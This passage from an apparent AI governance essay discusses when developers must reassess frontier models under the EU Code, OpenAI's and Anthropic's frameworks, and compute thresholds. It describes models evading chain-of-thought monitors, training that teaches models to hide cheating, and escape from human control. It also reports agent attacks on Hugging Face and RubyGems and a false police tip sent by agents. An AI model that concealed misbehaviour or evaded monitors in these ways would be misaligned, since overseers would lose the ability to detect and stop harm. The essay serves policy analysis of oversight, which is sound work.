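One general problem is that developers decide much of this themselves. Martino Lena objects that the AI Office enforces rules whose central terms, including "safe" and "frontier", still depend partly on companies' own criteria. Companies also don't have to disclose their choice of when to stop testing as a decision that others could question. Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating them. The word "known" in the similarity test has a related effect, because a company that has not measured how often its model conceals misbehaviour may know of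 no difference between that model and the previous one.

### Astra and the AI Office

GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026 gave people a reason to look at these provisions. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported Ryan Greenblatt's alarm that the model seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". Constantin pointed out that Jakub Pachocki had co-authored the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which recommended that developers evaluate and report monitorability, and that the Code has developers file such a report with the AI Office.

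The *Code of Practice* lists reduced legibility as an example of information that might be relevant, but it does not require a developer to run a standard test or reach a particular score. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability, which would help to fill this gap (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*).

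Even without such a standard, OpenAI published a section of about 27 pages on monitorability in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), including tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The Stack reported that these tests confirmed OpenAI's own account of the model's monitoring problems.

The AI Office can find out more than the public can, because developers must keep a detailed description of a model's architecture and provide it on request. The office could ask how many times Astra runs its layers for each token, and what happens if OpenAI raises that number after release. More loops would mean more computing at the time of use, which is one of the Code's examples of a change that can require an updated report. The existing rules can therefore address Greenblatt's worry about a "dial", as long as the developer or the office considers the resulting change material.

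Astra's legal treatment would have been much the same whether or not looping was a new idea. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that Astra is the first model the company has placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. A model with that increase in ability could hardly count as similarly safe to its predecessor, at least for cyberattacks, so its capability alone was enough to require new work.

### What prompts a new assessment inside companies

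OpenAI's rules also depend heavily on capability. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High level in a dangerous field needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for this reason. The framework is changing. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that new monitoring was adding about 20 per cent to the company's computing costs.

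OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements in the EU and California. OpenAI says it will decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and will not consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. The equivalent exception in the EU Code applies only if capabilities, propensities and affordances have all stayed the same. Suppose further training left a model's abilities unchanged but made it more likely to hide its mistakes. The six-month check would then require an update under the Code's wording but not, by itself, under OpenAI's. OpenAI would still have to update the report if it had grounds to think the change undermined its case for accepting the risk, but someone would first have to notice the change.

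The same framework takes legibility into account in its levels for loss of control. A model reaches Tier 2 when it has roughly an expert's abilities on long tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI calls most of these levels exploratory. They also describe the point a model has already reached, so a developer could lose much of its ability to monitor a model before the model reaches a new level.

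OpenAI's newer proposals come closer to treating a change in training as the trigger. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because new abilities can make a model's behaviour hard to predict. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. Requiring documentation for every run makes sense because reinforcement learning strengthened the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack even though the architecture and general method stayed the same.

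By November, OpenAI had also tied its safeguards to a model's stage of development. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes isolated environments during research; alignment tests and close monitoring when staff begin to use a model; and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after release. The company requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. Because a model gets more access and different work at each stage, even if its weights stay the same, these reviews catch a change in agency that a capability threshold can miss.

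The content of the safety case matters as much as its timing. Pachocki and colleagues call monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, but in the same study they expect more intelligent models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought. OpenAI will therefore need to show, for each generation, either that monitorability still supports the safety case or that something else has replaced it. Otherwise a new safety case could repeat an argument whose main premise has weakened since the last one.

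Anthropic has moved from a trigger based on scale towards regular reporting. The 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy called for a comprehensive assessment when a model represented a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing. Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements could also trigger one. Version 3, introduced in February 2026, relies on Risk Reports every three to six months. A regular schedule helps because nobody has to identify a breakthrough before looking again. But a new report can still rest partly on old evidence, and the August 2026 report used Anthropic's experience with earlier models as one of its arguments.

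### Why training compute is a poor trigger

Some laws first classify a model by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, while California's law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be above the EU's threshold and below California's, although it would behave the same way in both places.

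Nicholas Caputo argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025) that governments had largely assumed developers would reach more advanced abilities by scaling up pretraining. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer when someone uses it, which can improve results without adding to the computation used in training. A law based on pretraining scale could miss such a model even if it was more capable than the models the law covered.

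Anthropic has since provided strong evidence for this from its own models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders had generally overestimated the figure. He said that many recent gains in ability came from better algorithms, not only more computing, though computing remains an important basis for AI research.

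Pretraining loss is no better at ranking finished models. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) cites figures from Kaplan's December 2026 article in which Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (about 0.876 compared with 0.902) but scored 137 to o3's 149. A developer can also change the reported loss by changing its training setup or the test format. Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Measuring evasion would help most in deciding whether old evidence from monitors still applies.

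Anthropic's preferred legal response is a lower compute threshold. McCandlish said that relying only on 10²⁶ had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, 凤凰网 reports. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, although McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. A lower threshold would bring more capable models under the law, but regulators could not use it to identify which of those models' test results were no longer reliable, because a new grader or set of tools can matter a great deal while using very little extra compute.

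### A duty to keep AI monitorable

Another approach is to stop developers from destroying an important kind of evidence. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue for a legal duty to keep AI monitorable. They say advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI, because AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. Their examples include the Hugging Face attack, an earlier attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems, and a false tip that Anthropic agents sent to a police department. After incidents like these, investigators need to learn what the agents were doing and why.

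A duty of this kind could prevent the slow decline that is possible when each model is compared only with the one before it. Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of a model's misbehaviour, and regulators treat a drop of 2 percentage points as too small to matter. The catch rate could then fall to 70 per cent over ten new models, even though each one passed its comparison. With a fixed minimum of 80 per cent, the sixth model would fail, because the monitor would catch only 78 per cent of its misbehaviour.

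Choosing what to measure is difficult, because a required minimum for chain-of-thought monitoring alone could discourage a developer from adopting a design that writes out less of its reasoning but is easier to monitor through its internal activations. A workable requirement would have to cover the whole monitoring system, including its false alarms. Even then, it would preserve only the evidence that comes from monitoring, and a change in a model's rewards could make it behave much worse while leaving it just as easy to monitor.

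### Three changes under two rules

Suppose a company has fully assessed a coding agent that reasons in text, and no grader saw its reasoning during training. The company then makes three variants. The first runs its layers four times for each token instead of once. The second is trained with a grader that penalises any reasoning that mentions cheating. The third is the original model on chips that run it twice as fast. All three have the same intended use as the original and score no higher on capability benchmarks, so greater measured ability can't be the reason to reassess any of them.

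The table applies the test from device law by analogy, because that law covers neither the company nor its model. The table applies the EU's similarity test only to the risk of losing control.

| Change | Substantial equivalence | The EU's similarity test |
|---|---|---|
| Looped layers | Could pass with data showing that monitors work as well as before | Fails if the company knows that weaker monitoring materially increases the risk |
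| A grader that reads the reasoning | Depends on whether training counts as a technological characteristic | Should fail, because a material increase in hidden misbehaviour is foreseeable |
| Faster chips | Should pass if the model's outputs are unchanged | Usually passes, but may fail if people have less time to stop the agent |

Looped layers are clearly a different technology, but the company can measure how much reasoning the variant does without writing it down, a question that already applied to the original model. If the variant instead reasoned for thousands of steps in hidden numbers, the company would have to ask what evidence could replace the chain of thought, and the comparison with the original would probably fail. The EU's test also lets the company judge each risk separately. Less visible reasoning might rule out reusing the evidence on loss of control but not the evidence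 on harmful manipulation.

The rules differ most on the new reward design. Device law compares finished products, and this variant has the same architecture and much the same benchmark scores as the original. A regulator who looked only at those features could conclude that the technology was the same and approve the variant without considering its training. If the regulator counted training as a feature, the variant would raise the question of whether it had learned to hide its cheating, which did not apply to the original. The EU's rules make it easier to count training as a feature, because the company has to describe how the training method differs. The experiments by OpenAI and Google on graded reasoning also make it hard to argue that the problem was unforeseeable.

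Faster chips let an agent take more actions before anyone intervenes, though for a chatbot they would nearly always be harmless. OpenAI can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In that time, an agent that takes a step every five seconds could take seven more steps, and the same agent on chips twice as fast could take 14. The company could reuse its evidence about which actions the model chooses, but it would need to retest whether its monitors and staff could stop a harmful action in time.
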